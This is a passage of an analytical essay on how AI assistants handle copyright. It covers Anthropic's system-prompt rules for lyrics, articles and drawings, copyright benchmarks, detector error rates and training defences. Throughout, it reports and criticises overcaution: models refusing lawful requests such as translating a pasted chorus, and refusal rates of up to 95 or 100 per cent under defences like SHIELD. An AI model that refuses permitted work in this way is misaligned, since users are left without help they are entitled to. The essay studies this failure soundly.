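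The best way to reconcile these is to ask who supplied the text. Claude should decline to translate a song from memory but can translate a chorus the user pastes in. Anthropic lets Claude describe and analyse works in any case, and a translation for someone who doesn't read the language serves much the same purpose.

Claude may not always behave this way. In an online discussion of the prompt, one user complained that Claude would not translate a single verse of "Tu vuò fà l'americano", a Neapolitan hit from 1956. This is an anecdote without a transcript. The user also described the problem as an old one, so the September rules did not cause it.

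Claude may also have unpublished rules on articles. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about its ability to end a conversation, which the published prompt does not mention, and got a detailed procedure in reply. According to the reply, the procedure came from extra instructions that Anthropic adds for particular features, including web search and citation. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this description is plausible because Anthropic would need to put the procedure somewhere.

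A separate guide for developers, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1へのプロンプト*, warns that Fable 5.1 is more likely than Fable 5 to repeat passages from the source without marking them as quotations when it summarises documents. So, at least before developers added their own instructions, Fable 5.1 had become more prone to reproducing passages from articles, which Anthropic had told it not to do.

The guide recommends adding a worked example to the system prompt. In Anthropic's example, a user asks how two newspapers covered the closure of a bridge. The model answer describes where the papers agree and differ instead of going through each article in order. It gives each paper's reporting in a sentence or two of indirect speech and quotes only two words, from an editorial. A summary written this way avoids copying an article's structure or sentences. The example also shows that Anthropic does not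 always apply "in whole or in part" to short quotations.

Neither the guide nor the prompt covers a user who pastes in one article, such as the Millbrook investigation, and insists on a close paraphrase for a website.

### Sonic and the caterpillar

Claude has no image generator like OpenAI's and Midjourney's, but it can draw by writing code in formats such as SVG, which describes a picture as shapes and coordinates. Willison suspects that Anthropic had not worried about copied pictures before and that Fable may now draw well enough to make them a concern.

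The rules for drawings are much more explicit about disguise than the rules for text. Claude must consider what the described elements would "add up to" once drawn, whether or not the user has named anything. It may not draw a known character, even with a different pose, colours, style or scene. Courts take a similar approach to distinctive characters. Under these rules, Claude would have to decline the third request for Sergeant Plover, which described a small round bird with a police helmet over her eyes but never named her.

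Anthropic illustrates the rule with a parent who wants a birthday banner showing a fast blue hedgehog, because their son "loves that little guy". Claude identifies the hedgehog as Sonic, says in one sentence that it won't draw him, and makes a banner with a skateboarding axolotl instead. It does not offer a green hedgehog or a blue fox, since either might still be recognizable as Sonic.

In another example, the user names *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* and asks for the closest possible copy of its cover. Claude explains that the cover is Eric Carle's and that a rearranged version would still show his caterpillar. It offers instead to design an original picture-book cover with bold, hand-painted colours, simple shapes and an invented creature, or to discuss the composition, palette and typography of the real one. The new cover would borrow Carle's general style, so Anthropic evidently treats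 style as free to use, as copyright law does.

Claude must also avoid helping the user get from the substitute to the original. It names the work once but does not describe how the original looks or list the features it is leaving out. It may not say what would make its drawing closer to the original, even if the user asks for a critique. ChatGPT, by contrast, refused to imitate the photographer Alex Webb but then described his look. Anthropic lets Claude describe protected pictures in words on request, however, so a user can still get a description of Sonic by asking for one separately. The test of the finished picture should stop Claude from drawing him from that description.

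Some models have trouble avoiding disguised variants. After the prompt appeared, a user reported that the free version of Claude had declined to draw Sonic and then offered an original hedgehog mascot that was also blue and fast, which is the kind of variant Anthropic wanted to prevent. This is only one report, and the free version may have used a different model with other instructions.

Anthropic writes that Claude is "happy to write creative content involving fictional characters", so Claude could write the parent a bedtime story about Sonic, or a story in which Sergeant Plover retires to the coast, but could not draw either character. Copyright law does not explain this difference, since a written character can be protected too. There is a practical reason, which is that a drawing of Sonic can replace a licensed banner or T-shirt, while a new story for one child replaces very little.

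### The constitution's method

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a long description of the values and character it wants the model to have. The constitution generally favors good judgment over strict rules because rules fail in unforeseen situations. It also says that an unhelpful answer is not automatically safe, because refusing has downsides even when it is the right choice.

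The constitution recommends that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and ask which response would be the best policy for all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million means harm. Others are fine even if most senders have bad motives, because little harm could follow. Claude should also consider how much its help adds to what people can easily get elsewhere.

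The constitution's brief guidance on copyright is that Claude should care about creators' rights and not help infringe them, but should recognise that most engagement with existing works can be legitimate and valuable, including analysis, brief quotation and parody. The September prompt is hard to reconcile with this, because its ban on reproducing even part of a poem rules out brief quotation and its ban on drawing known characters rules out visual parody.

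Anthropic can reasonably claim the authority to give Claude these instructions. The constitution allows companies that deploy Claude to restrict what it does for legitimate business reasons, and Anthropic is one of those companies in its own apps. The constitution also lets Claude weigh legal and financial harm to Anthropic. Claude can therefore follow the prompt without violating the constitution. The restrictions could still be poorly chosen, and the constitution's own method is a fair way to test that.

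The method supports Anthropic's rule when someone asks for the words of the porch-light song without pasting in any text. Nearly everyone who sends this request wants to sing along or settle an argument. A licensed site has the words, so a refusal delays most of them by less than a minute. Each recital harms the publisher only slightly, but Claude would be reciting songs to a very large number of people and would sometimes get the words wrong.

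The same method favors helping a user who pastes in a chorus and wants to understand it. Most people who make this request are learners and fans who already have the words, so refusing would protect almost nobody.

The Sonic birthday banner is a harder case. Almost none of the parents who ask for one will sell it. A few would otherwise have bought a licensed banner, but most would have copied a picture from the internet. If only the interests of the parents and Sonic's owner mattered, Claude should probably draw Sonic. But the risk to Anthropic changes the answer, because film studios are already suing companies whose systems draw their characters on request, and a court would view a company making thousands of these banners differently from a single harmless banner in someone's home.

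### Firm rules or case-by-case judgment

A firm rule has the advantage of being predictable. A music publisher can type in 500 song titles and check whether Claude follows the rule, which would be much harder if the instruction were to use good judgment about lyrics. Anthropic particularly needs this predictability because its court-approved agreement with one group of publishers requires it to maintain guardrails while their lawsuit continues.

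Rules are also harder to argue with. A user can claim to be a teacher, or that the song is out of print, or that the use is fair. Any of these may be true, but a model that weighs each claim separately will sometimes grant a bad request after it has been reworded enough times. Fair use is especially hard to settle in a conversation, since judges disagree about it even after months of briefing. The constitution says that rules make sense where judgment is unreliable or where a firm commitment would discourage manipulation. It also includes cases where mistakes would be severe, but wrongly reproducing a chorus is a much less serious mistake.

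The critics' best argument is that the rules do not follow the line between lawful and unlawful use very closely:

| Request | Fable 5.1 prompt | US copyright law |
|---|---|---|
| Two lines of a recent poem, for an essay about it | Decline | Usually fair use |
| All the words of "I Got Rhythm" (1930) | Decline | Public domain |
| A pasted chorus in Spanish, to understand it | Unclear | Probably fair use by the user |
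| A pasted news article, reworded for the user's website | Not addressed | Probably infringes without permission |
| A cartoon mocking the Sergeant Plover strip | Write the script, decline the drawing | Probably fair use |
| A new story about Sergeant Plover | Write it | Largely untested |

The prompt's strictest rules apply to some harmless requests, but it does not cover the reworded article, which is the most likely of the six to replace someone's work. The ban on logos can also cause problems because it includes mock-ups of web pages. A programmer who wants a login page with Google's sign-in button needs Google's logo on it, and Google publishes the logo for that purpose.

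Anthropic could fix most of these problems by rewording its rules, without abandoning them. It could replace the 1929 cutoff with a 95-year term, allow short quotations with credit, and exempt text that the user supplies for private reading. A parody exception would be harder, since a user can call almost any drawing a parody, but Claude can usually tell from the request whether there is a joke and what it is about.

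Another objection concerns Claude's character. The constitution warns that training a model to follow a narrow rule even where it doesn't serve the person may lead the model to see itself more generally as something that cares more about covering itself than about helping. This worry applies less to the September rules because they are in a system prompt, which does not change the model itself. It would apply fully if Anthropic also trained Claude to follow them.

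Anthropic's engineers have recently argued for fewer rules and examples. Anthropic's post *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) describes removing more than 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, who says examples "tend to constrain" the newest models because the models are more imaginative than the examples. But five weeks after that post, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a long list of prohibitions and two detailed examples about pictures.

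Copyright differs from programming because few users try to talk a coding agent out of its instructions, but Shihipar's point about examples seems to hold here too. When Willison typed in the parent's request for a blue hedgehog, Claude produced the same skateboarding axolotl as in the prompt. Anthropic wanted Claude to invent an original character. Claude might do so more often if the prompt kept the rule and left out the axolotl, though one test is not much evidence.

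## Measuring whether a model handles these requests well

One test prompt, such as Willison's request for a blue hedgehog, can't show how often a model produces near-equivalents or refuses lawful requests. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test requests with a scoring method. Most copyright benchmarks focus on whether the model produces near-equivalents, and some count refusing a lawful request as a success.

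### 50,000 requests about text in pictures

In *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 vision-language models. They showed the models pictures of passages from 100 books, 50 BBC and CNN articles, 50 of the most-streamed songs on Spotify and 50 pages of software documentation. Each request asked the model to repeat the text, paraphrase it, translate it into French or extract one sentence from it. Each of these four requests had ten wordings.

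Every passage came in five versions. One had no copyright notice. The other four had either "All rights reserved" or the work's original notice, placed in the picture or in the accompanying text. With 250 passages, five versions, four tasks and ten wordings, there were 50,000 tests.

The table shows the percentage of requests that five of the models refused. The first five columns of figures are for passages without a notice.

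| Model | Repeat | Extract | Paraphrase | Translate | Average | Average with original notice in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 53 | 8 | 95 | 62 | 73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Notices had an uneven effect. Claude was four times as likely to refuse when the original notice appeared in the text, but GPT-4o ignored the same notice when it was inside the picture. Xu and colleagues conclude that 11 of the 12 models struggle to respect copyrighted content. Newer models have replaced all of those in the table, so the figures are weak evidence about current assistants, and the scoring method is of more lasting interest.

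A copyright notice is not obviously a reason for a model to refuse more often. Copyright protects a new book with or without a notice, and a notice is only weak evidence about whether the user has permission. It is useful mainly for its name and year, which a model can use to work out who might own the text and whether the copyright has expired.

### Lawful requests that count as violations

Xu and colleagues treat all four tasks as potential infringements and score a higher refusal rate as better. But their basic prompts leave out who owns the text and why the user wants it reworked. GPT-4o therefore gets the best translation score in the study by refusing 95 per cent of requests, although many people who send such a request just want to read something in a language they know. On the better reading of OpenAI's exception for supplied text, GPT-4o should have translated these passages. Every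 refusal of the extraction task also improves the score, even though the task asks for a single sentence, which is rarely enough to infringe.

Some of the material was also free to copy. Xu and colleagues took 25 of their 250 sources from the documentation of Hugging Face, an AI company. Hugging Face publishes the documentation for its Transformers library under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt it if they keep the notices. Models refused requests about documentation least often, which Xu and colleagues interpreted as a high risk of infringement, but complying was the right behaviour for openly licensed pages. Their book list also includes Thomas Wolfe's *Look Homeward, Angel* (1929), whose American copyright ran out at the end of 2024, and *Peter Pan*, which is older unless they used a modern retelling.

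GPT-4 classified the responses, with instructions to count an answer as a refusal if it was irrelevant or did not address the request. A model that misread the picture and gave an irrelevant answer could therefore be scored as respecting copyright. This may explain part of the 11 per cent refusal rate on the repetition task for LLaVA-1.5 7B, a small and fairly weak model. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4 in 99 per cent of 300 sampled cases, which is good evidence that it could recognise a refusal but does not show whether the refusals were justified.

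The study tests CopyGuard, an add-on that looks up a text's copyright status and warns the model about risky requests. CopyGuard raised Claude's average refusal rate from 7 to 64 per cent. To check whether it also blocked harmless requests, Xu and colleagues tried 80 requests about unprotected text and 80 requests to summarise, discuss or identify protected text. They reported no refusals, but list results for only one model, LLaVA-1.5 7B. With no refusals in 80 attempts, the true rate could still be nearly 4 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence limit.

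A bigger problem is that neither set contained a lawful paraphrase or translation of protected text, where wrong refusals are most likely. CopyGuard's instructions use a request to rephrase a paragraph "in simpler terms" as an example of likely infringement, but people who are learning a language or find reading difficult often ask for this.

### Word overlap and similarity of meaning

Xu and colleagues also measured how closely each output matched its source. For repetition and extraction, they used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed (the longest common subsequence). If the series has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, the score is usually 2*L* / (*m* + *n*).

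The first sentence of the story about Hanne has 21 words, and the version with swapped synonyms has 22. They share 13 words in order (Hanne, the, clock, eleven, minutes, so, that, the, before, her, brother, could, it), so the ROUGE-L score is 26/43, or 0.60. A complete French version of the sentence might be "Chaque soir, Hanne avançait de onze minutes l'horloge du port, si bien que le ferry partait avant que son frère puisse y monter." It has 23 words and shares only "Hanne", "minutes" and "ferry" with the English, so it scores 6/44, or 0.14. The lawful one-line summary scores 0.10 against the whole 60-word story. A filter that relied on ROUGE-L would therefore give the translation and the summary similar scores.

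Embedding similarity compares meaning instead. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of usually hundreds of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. Software then compares two vectors, *u* and *v*, by their cosine: *u·v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

A simple example shows the weakness of this method. Suppose three numbers record how much a text is about siblings, departures and clocks. The story might get (3, 3, 2), and so would a faithful translation, which gives a cosine of 1. The summary omits the doctored clock, which is among the details copyright most clearly protects, so it gets (3, 3, 0). Its cosine with the story is still 18 / (√22 × √18), or 0.90, which indicates that the two are very similar.

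| Output | ROUGE-L | Toy cosine | Takes protected expression? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swap | 0.60 | 1.00 | Yes |
| French translation | 0.14 | 1.00 | Yes |
| One-line summary | 0.10 | 0.90 | No |

Xu and colleagues scored translations by their similarity to a reference translation. A more accurate translation therefore gets a higher risk score, and a model that translates badly appears to respect copyright more. For paraphrases they used BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with the word closest in meaning in the other. All 12 models scored between 80 and 91 per cent. Gemini refused almost no paraphrase requests but had the lowest score, which the study would count as the least risky.

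No single threshold would suit every kind of text. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes thick protection, which covers a novel's plot and characters as well as its words, from thin protection, which covers little beyond near-identical copying. It puts factual news articles at the thin end, protected only against verbatim copying. That goes a little too far, since the company that sold abstracts of Japanese business news lost in court without copying word for word. But the general point is right, so the same similarity score can indicate infringement for a novel and lawful reporting for a news story.

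### Benchmarks for copied plots and characters

*CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark for non-literal copying. It also tests for literal copying by giving a model 200 words from a novel and comparing its continuation with the next 50 words, counting a ROUGE-L score above 0.8 as a copy. The synonym swap of the Hanne story would easily score below that threshold.

To measure non-literal copying, Chen and colleagues used 118 novels that have CliffsNotes study guides. GPT-4 picked about 20 important events from each guide's plot summary. The researchers then gave the tested model the beginning of a story based on one of the events and asked it to write an original story. A smaller model checked which of the other events appeared in it. They counted a story as event copying if it included more than five of those events. For character names, they used a threshold of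 three, excluding any name already in the prompt.

Larger models copied more. In Llama 3, literal copying rose from 0.2 per cent of cases in the 8-billion-parameter version to 10.5 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter version, while event copying rose from 2.3 to 6.9 per cent and character copying from 4.5 to 15.6 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo copied text less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.4 against 2.0 per cent) but copied events more often (3.4 against 1.5 per cent), so a test of exact wording alone would not have detected the increase in event copying.

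Human annotators confirmed only 68 per cent of the events that the automatic checker reported. The check on names was much more accurate, but it would miss a character whom the model had copied and renamed. The checker also gives stock events the same weight as inventive ones. Chen and colleagues sensibly warn against drawing legal conclusions from the scores.

Later work has measured similarity more carefully but has not solved the main problem. *CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to memorise five novels, including *Dracula*. Passages from unrelated books had an average cosine similarity of about 0.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.095. The paper set its threshold 3.09 standard deviations above that average, at 0.625, so that only about one unrelated pair in 1,000 should exceed it.

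By this measure, 5 per cent of the model's answers to questions about the plots were suspicious. When two language researchers and a law student read 50 of the answers, at least two of the three readers flagged 48 per cent of them. Alshehyari and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure "cannot distinguish a benign summary from a detailed plot paraphrase", the distinction that matters most for requests to rework a text.

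The study also measured wrong refusals, which is an advance. The defence with the lowest similarity figures refused 84 per cent of the plot questions before the model wrote anything, and 16 per cent of the factual questions that it should have answered, such as who Jonathan Harker is. These figures understate over-refusal, because the study treats a request to describe Harker's first meeting with Dracula as one that the model must not answer in detail, although a student might ask it while revising for an exam.

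Translation is still largely untested in this research. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) says that task-specific methods may be needed for some kinds of copying, such as reproducing the first chapter of a Harry Potter novel in Spanish or a chapter of another novel in capital letters. It leaves fuller testing to future work. *ISACL* (2025), which looks for signs of copying in a model's internal activity, found paraphrased copying harder to detect than literal copying.

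### Language models as judges

Because similarity scores are crude, some researchers ask a language model to compare the texts. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) describes PSALM, a set of ten model evaluators based on EU copyright law. Six score the similarity of writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and fictional world. The other four consider parody, pastiche, quotation and stock material. Each evaluator answers several narrower questions and combines the answers using weights that Scharrenberg and Sun chose by judgment. It then gives one of five verdicts, from "clearly different" to "near-identical".

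PSALM assesses plot, characters and stock material separately, which is much closer to what courts do than computing a single cosine similarity. But it treats writing style as a sign of infringement, although anyone may imitate a style. It also measures how similar two texts are overall on each dimension, whereas the EU's highest court asked in December 2025 whether recognisable creative elements had survived. A report that copied only the unchanging rust and the child on the tricycle from the Millbrook investigation could get a low overall score and still infringe.

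Scharrenberg and Sun have not compared PSALM's verdicts with those of lawyers or courts. Nobody else appears to have published such a comparison for substantial similarity either, so the best available evidence comes from other legal tasks, and it is mixed:

- Posner (2026), in *Judge AI*, found that language models decided cases more formalistically than human judges, much as law students do, and were not swayed by sympathy for a party.
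- In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges scored answers about human rights cases. They agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their scores had only a weak correlation with the human average, between 0.16 and 0.33.
- *BenGER* (2026) reports better results for German legal problems, where a model judge's average marks almost exactly matched those of human reviewers. But its correlation with humans on whether the result was correct fell from 0.76 for answers written by people to 0.62 for answers written by models.
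- An older model, GPT-4o, was too generous. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), it gave answers to a Polish legal exam higher marks than the official examiners did and overlooked many of the weaknesses they had found.

A formalistic judge might do quite well at separating the protected and unprotected parts of two texts. It is a less natural substitute for a jury, because some American tests measure jurors' own reactions as ordinary readers. The German result is also worrying because a model wrote every output that an assistant needs to check. If three model judges agree on a borderline retelling, their agreement may come from a shared bias.

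### Scores for following the Model Spec

Evaluators can also check whether a model follows its developer's published rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models with 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded every response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Overall compliance rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 per cent. Some shortfall is deliberate, because OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour it expects up to three months ahead, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

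Guo and Wolfe report scores for the whole Spec and for its main sections, but not for the rule on respecting creators. OpenAI's instructions for the test code, *Model Spec Evals*, explain how to run it on selected clauses, so an outsider could calculate that score. The score wouldn't mean much, because the test has fewer than three prompts per clause on average. OpenAI sampled each prompt 20 times for its published results, which shows how consistent a model is on those prompts but not how it handles other situations.

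*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 20 prompts for each of 46 statements in an earlier version of the Spec and charted the scores for each statement. It found that model judges sometimes follow a rule's wording in ways that defeat its purpose. For example, under one rule the assistant should prevent imminent harm while giving only generic advice, and the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR on someone who needed it.

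The creators' rule is open to the same mistake because it requires the assistant both to respect creators and to help the user. The simplified Spec in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reduces it to "Respect creators and their rights". A judge given only those five words would have no reason to mark down a model for refusing to translate a chorus the user pasted in.

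Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models follow their specs. For this rule, a useful report would give figures for both the near-equivalents the model should not have supplied and the lawful requests it refused.

### What a 5 per cent error rate does

The share of substitution requests a detector catches and the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags both matter, because most requests to rework a text are harmless. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 such requests, and 40 of them seek a substitute for the original. A detector catches 90 per cent of the 40, or 36, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 960, or 48. If the assistant refuses everything the detector flags, it will refuse 84 requests, and only 36 of those refusals, or 43 per cent, will be correct.

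Suppose 40 of 1,000 requests are for substitutes, and a detector correctly flags 90 per cent of those for refusal but wrongly flags 48 of the other requests. The detector is correct about 94.8 per cent of the requests, while an assistant that never refused anything would be correct about 96 per cent. A benchmark made up entirely of requests for substitutes would measure the 90 per cent detection rate but not the 48 mistakes. At the 16 per cent rate of wrong refusals that Alshehyari and colleagues measured, there would be about 154 mistakes, and fewer than one refusal in five would be right.

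These proportions are invented, and developers don't publish the real ones. If 200 of the 1,000 requests sought a substitute, 82 per cent of the same detector's refusals would be right. A service that attracts many people who want to reword other sites' articles could therefore justify a stricter filter than a general assistant. If only 40 of the 1,000 requests sought a substitute, nine in ten refusals would be right only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than 4 of the other 960, about 0.4 per cent.

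The two errors arguably aren't equally serious, since a wrong refusal may waste a few minutes of a user's time, while a published substitute may reduce an author's sales. This is a fair reason to accept more false alarms about whole novels than about single verses, and also a reason not to refuse every flagged request. If the assistant instead asks about translation rights or offers a short summary with credit, most of the 48 people will lose very little.

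### Pairs of requests that differ in one fact

A better test would use pairs of requests that are identical except for one fact that ought to change the answer. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) did something similar with pictures, asking AI agents to choose images for websites, merchandise and slide decks from 100 public-domain photographs and 100 similar stock photographs. An agent could tell the two kinds apart only by reading the copyright notice in each file's data.

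Some instructions were neutral, while others reminded the agent to respect copyright, said the job was urgent, or said the user didn't care about licences. Hui and colleagues recorded whether the agent completed the task and whether it used a restricted picture. They also gave the same tasks to people without legal training. Under neutral instructions, agents and people chose restricted pictures at similar rates. With a reminder to respect copyright, agents chose them substantially more often than people did.

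A suitable public-domain picture was always available, so an agent lost nothing by avoiding every doubtful one. For reworked text, the test also has to include requests where caution would deprive someone of legitimate help. Here are four possible pairs:

| Fact that changes | Request the assistant should fulfil | Matching request | Good response to the matching request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | "I wrote this investigation. Reword it closely for my website." | "Another site's reporter wrote this investigation. Reword it closely for my website." | A short item in its own words, with credit and a link |
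| Age of the work | "Give me the words of 'I Got Rhythm' (1930)." | "Give me the words of 'As Time Goes By' (1931)." | A description of the song and a pointer to a licensed lyrics site |
| Length of output | "Summarise this new novel in 200 words for my blog." | "Retell this new novel in 60,000 words for my blog." | A summary or review instead |
| Purpose | "Translate this chapter into Portuguese so that I can read it." | "Translate this chapter into Portuguese so that I can sell it." | A question about whether the user has the translation rights |

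The assistant should pass a pair only if it handles both requests well. If each request were scored separately, a model that refused everything or complied with everything could get half of them right, even though it would pass no pairs. The results should still list wrongful refusals and wrongful compliance separately, because a developer needs to know whether to make the model stricter or more helpful.

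Graders should also judge what the assistant wrote, not just whether it refused. In the ownership pair, a short credited item is better than a refusal, but a count of refusals would treat the credited item as a failure. To find copied detail, a grader could list an author's distinctive choices, leaving out stock material. For the story about Hanne, the list might include the clock set eleven minutes fast, the last night of October, the two tickets, the coat and the debt of time. The French version and the beat-by-beat retelling keep all or nearly all of these, while the one-line summary keeps none, so the list would separate outputs that ROUGE-L and embeddings confuse. Copyright lawyers would probably disagree about some of the entries.

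A model could pass the ownership pair by accepting every claim of ownership, so the test also needs some claims that are plainly false. For example, a user might paste in the first line of "As Time Goes By", say they wrote it last week and ask for the rest. The test also needs to be large. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an assistant wrongly refuses fewer than 0.4 per cent of lawful requests, a tester would need about 750 lawful requests with no wrong refusals.

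The correct answers will also change over time. The US copyright on the lyrics of "As Time Goes By" expires at the end of 2026. After that, an assistant that declines to recite them to an American user will be making a mistake.

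## Training and decoding methods that limit copying

A developer whose model fails tests like these can put checks around the model, retrain it, or change how it picks each word. Most published methods are designed to stop a model from reciting text it memorised in training. They do much less to prevent copying of text that a user pastes in, and the reasons help show what training for those requests would need.

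### SHIELD: detecting protected text

*SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that a developer can add to any finished model. The system first checks the prompt, or the model's draft answer, for passages from a library of protected works, using a small statistical model of which words follow which in each work. It then searches the web to check whether a matching work is still in copyright. If it is, the system gives the model worked examples of refusing to recite the text but agreeing to summarise it or name the author. The web search avoids the problem of a fixed cut-off year like the one in Anthropic's prompt.

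Liu and colleagues tested eight models by asking for the first 100 words of 50 copyrighted best-sellers, or by supplying the first 50 words and letting the model continue. Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, refused only 5 per cent of the time, and its longest copied run averaged 7.8 words. With the SHIELD defence, it refused 95 per cent of the time, and the average fell to 2.0 words. SHIELD raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 49 to 100 per cent. For books under copyright in some countries but not others, the rate rose from 40 to 100 per cent, so some users would be refused texts they may lawfully have.

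Liu and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it matched phrases such as "I apologize", so their refusal rates don't distinguish a flat refusal from an apology followed by a summary. Claude 3 Haiku gave the second kind of reply when asked for the start of *A Tale of Two Cities*, published in 1859. By this measure, it refused 75 per cent of requests for best-sellers that are out of copyright.

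SHIELD's detector checks for a work's original word sequences, so it has the same weakness as a lyrics filter. It misses a translation from memory but flags a chorus that a learner pastes in. Whether the learner then gets help depends on how well the worked examples cover translation.

### Training on lawyers' preferences

Refusal is often a poor answer even when the user has asked for too much. In *Nine Ways to Break Copyright Law and Why Our LLM Won’t*, Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025) trained models to offer a lawful alternative instead, with help from ten intellectual property lawyers. They call the result FUA-LLM, for "fair use aligned".

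The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on 252 decisions from the US Copyright Office's index of fair use cases. They then defined nine kinds of risky request, including translations, detailed summaries, fan fiction, alternative endings and copied code. GPT-4o drafted sample requests, which lawyers reviewed, and a smaller model produced 1,100 more of each kind. After filtering and checking, 9,000 requests remained. The fine-tuned Qwen and the ordinary Qwen each answered every request, and the lawyers used the four fair use factors to choose the better answer in each pair. The "18,000 examples" in the paper's abstract are the individual answers in these 9,000 pairs.

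The last step was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate grader. For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity:

> loss = −log σ(β × (Δ_chosen − Δ_rejected))

Δ_chosen is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the better answer since DPO began, and Δ_rejected is the same for the worse one. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds. At the start both changes are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the better answer's log-probability by 5 and lowers the other's by 5. Then σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. (This is the standard formula. Sen Sharma and colleagues print a shorter one that omits the comparison with the starting model.)

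In use, one program flags prompts that seem to involve protected works, and another checks the web. FUA-LLM answers only the prompts that both flag, and an ordinary model answers the rest.

Sen Sharma and colleagues compared their method with SHIELD on three small models. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Longest match with the source | ROUGE score | Helpfulness and safety combined |
|---|---|---|---|
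| Unmodified | 7.20 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| SHIELD | 2.06 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| FUA-LLM | 3.28 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of helpfulness (*H*) and safety (*S*), each scored from 0 to 1. With equal weights, it is 2*HS* / (*H* + *S*). A perfectly safe refusal with *S* = 1 and *H* = 0.1 scores only 0.18, so SHIELD's 0.21 is about what any system that mostly refuses would get. The measure favours the behaviour that FUA-LLM learned, but that seems fair because a refusal gives the user little help.

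The claim about copying is weaker. According to the abstract, FUA-LLM produced up to 20 per cent fewer problematic outputs than earlier systems, but SHIELD copied less than FUA-LLM by both measures of overlap in the table. Ten copyright experts rated FUA-LLM's answers 8.1 out of 10 on average, but the paper's table gives ratings only for FUA-LLM, so they can't be used to compare it with other systems.

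For requests to rework a text, the bigger problem is the choice of training data, which presents all nine kinds of request as infringement risks. The lawyers' categories class a translation as unauthorised, and fan fiction as derivative even when it is non-commercial. A model trained on these pairs will seldom be given an example where the right answer is simply the translation. In one printed example, a user asks how to reverse-engineer the charts in QlikView, a commercial data program, to build something similar. FUA-LLM's response warns that copying the program's functions would probably infringe copyright, then provides original code. The code is useful, but the warning is misleading because copyright does not protect algorithms and courts have allowed reverse engineering for compatible products.

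### Near access-freeness

Neither system guarantees anything. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, set out to provide a guarantee and called it near access-freeness. The name comes from the legal requirement of access. If a model behaves almost as though it had never seen a work, any likeness to that work is probably a coincidence. A model meets the condition if, for every protected work *C*, prompt *x* and output *y*:

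> *p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^*k* × safe_C(*y* | *x*)

- *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the developer's model answers prompt *x* with output *y*.
- safe_C is a comparison model trained without *C*, and safe_C(*y* | *x*) is the probability that it gives the same answer to the same prompt.
- *k* is an allowance, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the limit.

Adding up both sides over every near-equivalent of *C* gives the same inequality for the whole group.

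Take the Hanne story as *C* and set *k* at 20, so that 2^*k* is about a million. The probabilities for the comparison model are invented:

| Request | Chance that safe_C gives a near-equivalent | Limit on the real model |
|---|---|---|
| "Recite the magazine story about Hanne", with no text | 10⁻³⁰ | About 10⁻²⁴ |
| The story pasted in, with "swap the synonyms" | 0.95 | About 996,000, which is no limit |

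In the first row, the comparison model could produce the story only by an extremely unlikely chance, so even a million times that probability is negligible. In the second row, the comparison model is given the story and can reword it as well as any other model. A probability can't exceed 1, so a limit of 996,000 restricts nothing. Setting *k* to zero would barely help, because the real model could still produce the near-equivalent 95 per cent of the time.

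Vyas and colleagues discuss an extreme version of this, in which the user pastes in a text and asks the model to print it. They consider the result reasonable and compare it to pasting a protected text into a word processor, where nobody would blame the software. This is a good answer to their question, which is how much the model's output depends on having trained on *C*. When the user supplies the source, the output hardly depends on that training. But an assistant, unlike a word processor, can translate a pasted novel into Portuguese well enough to sell, so the comparison does not settle whether it should.

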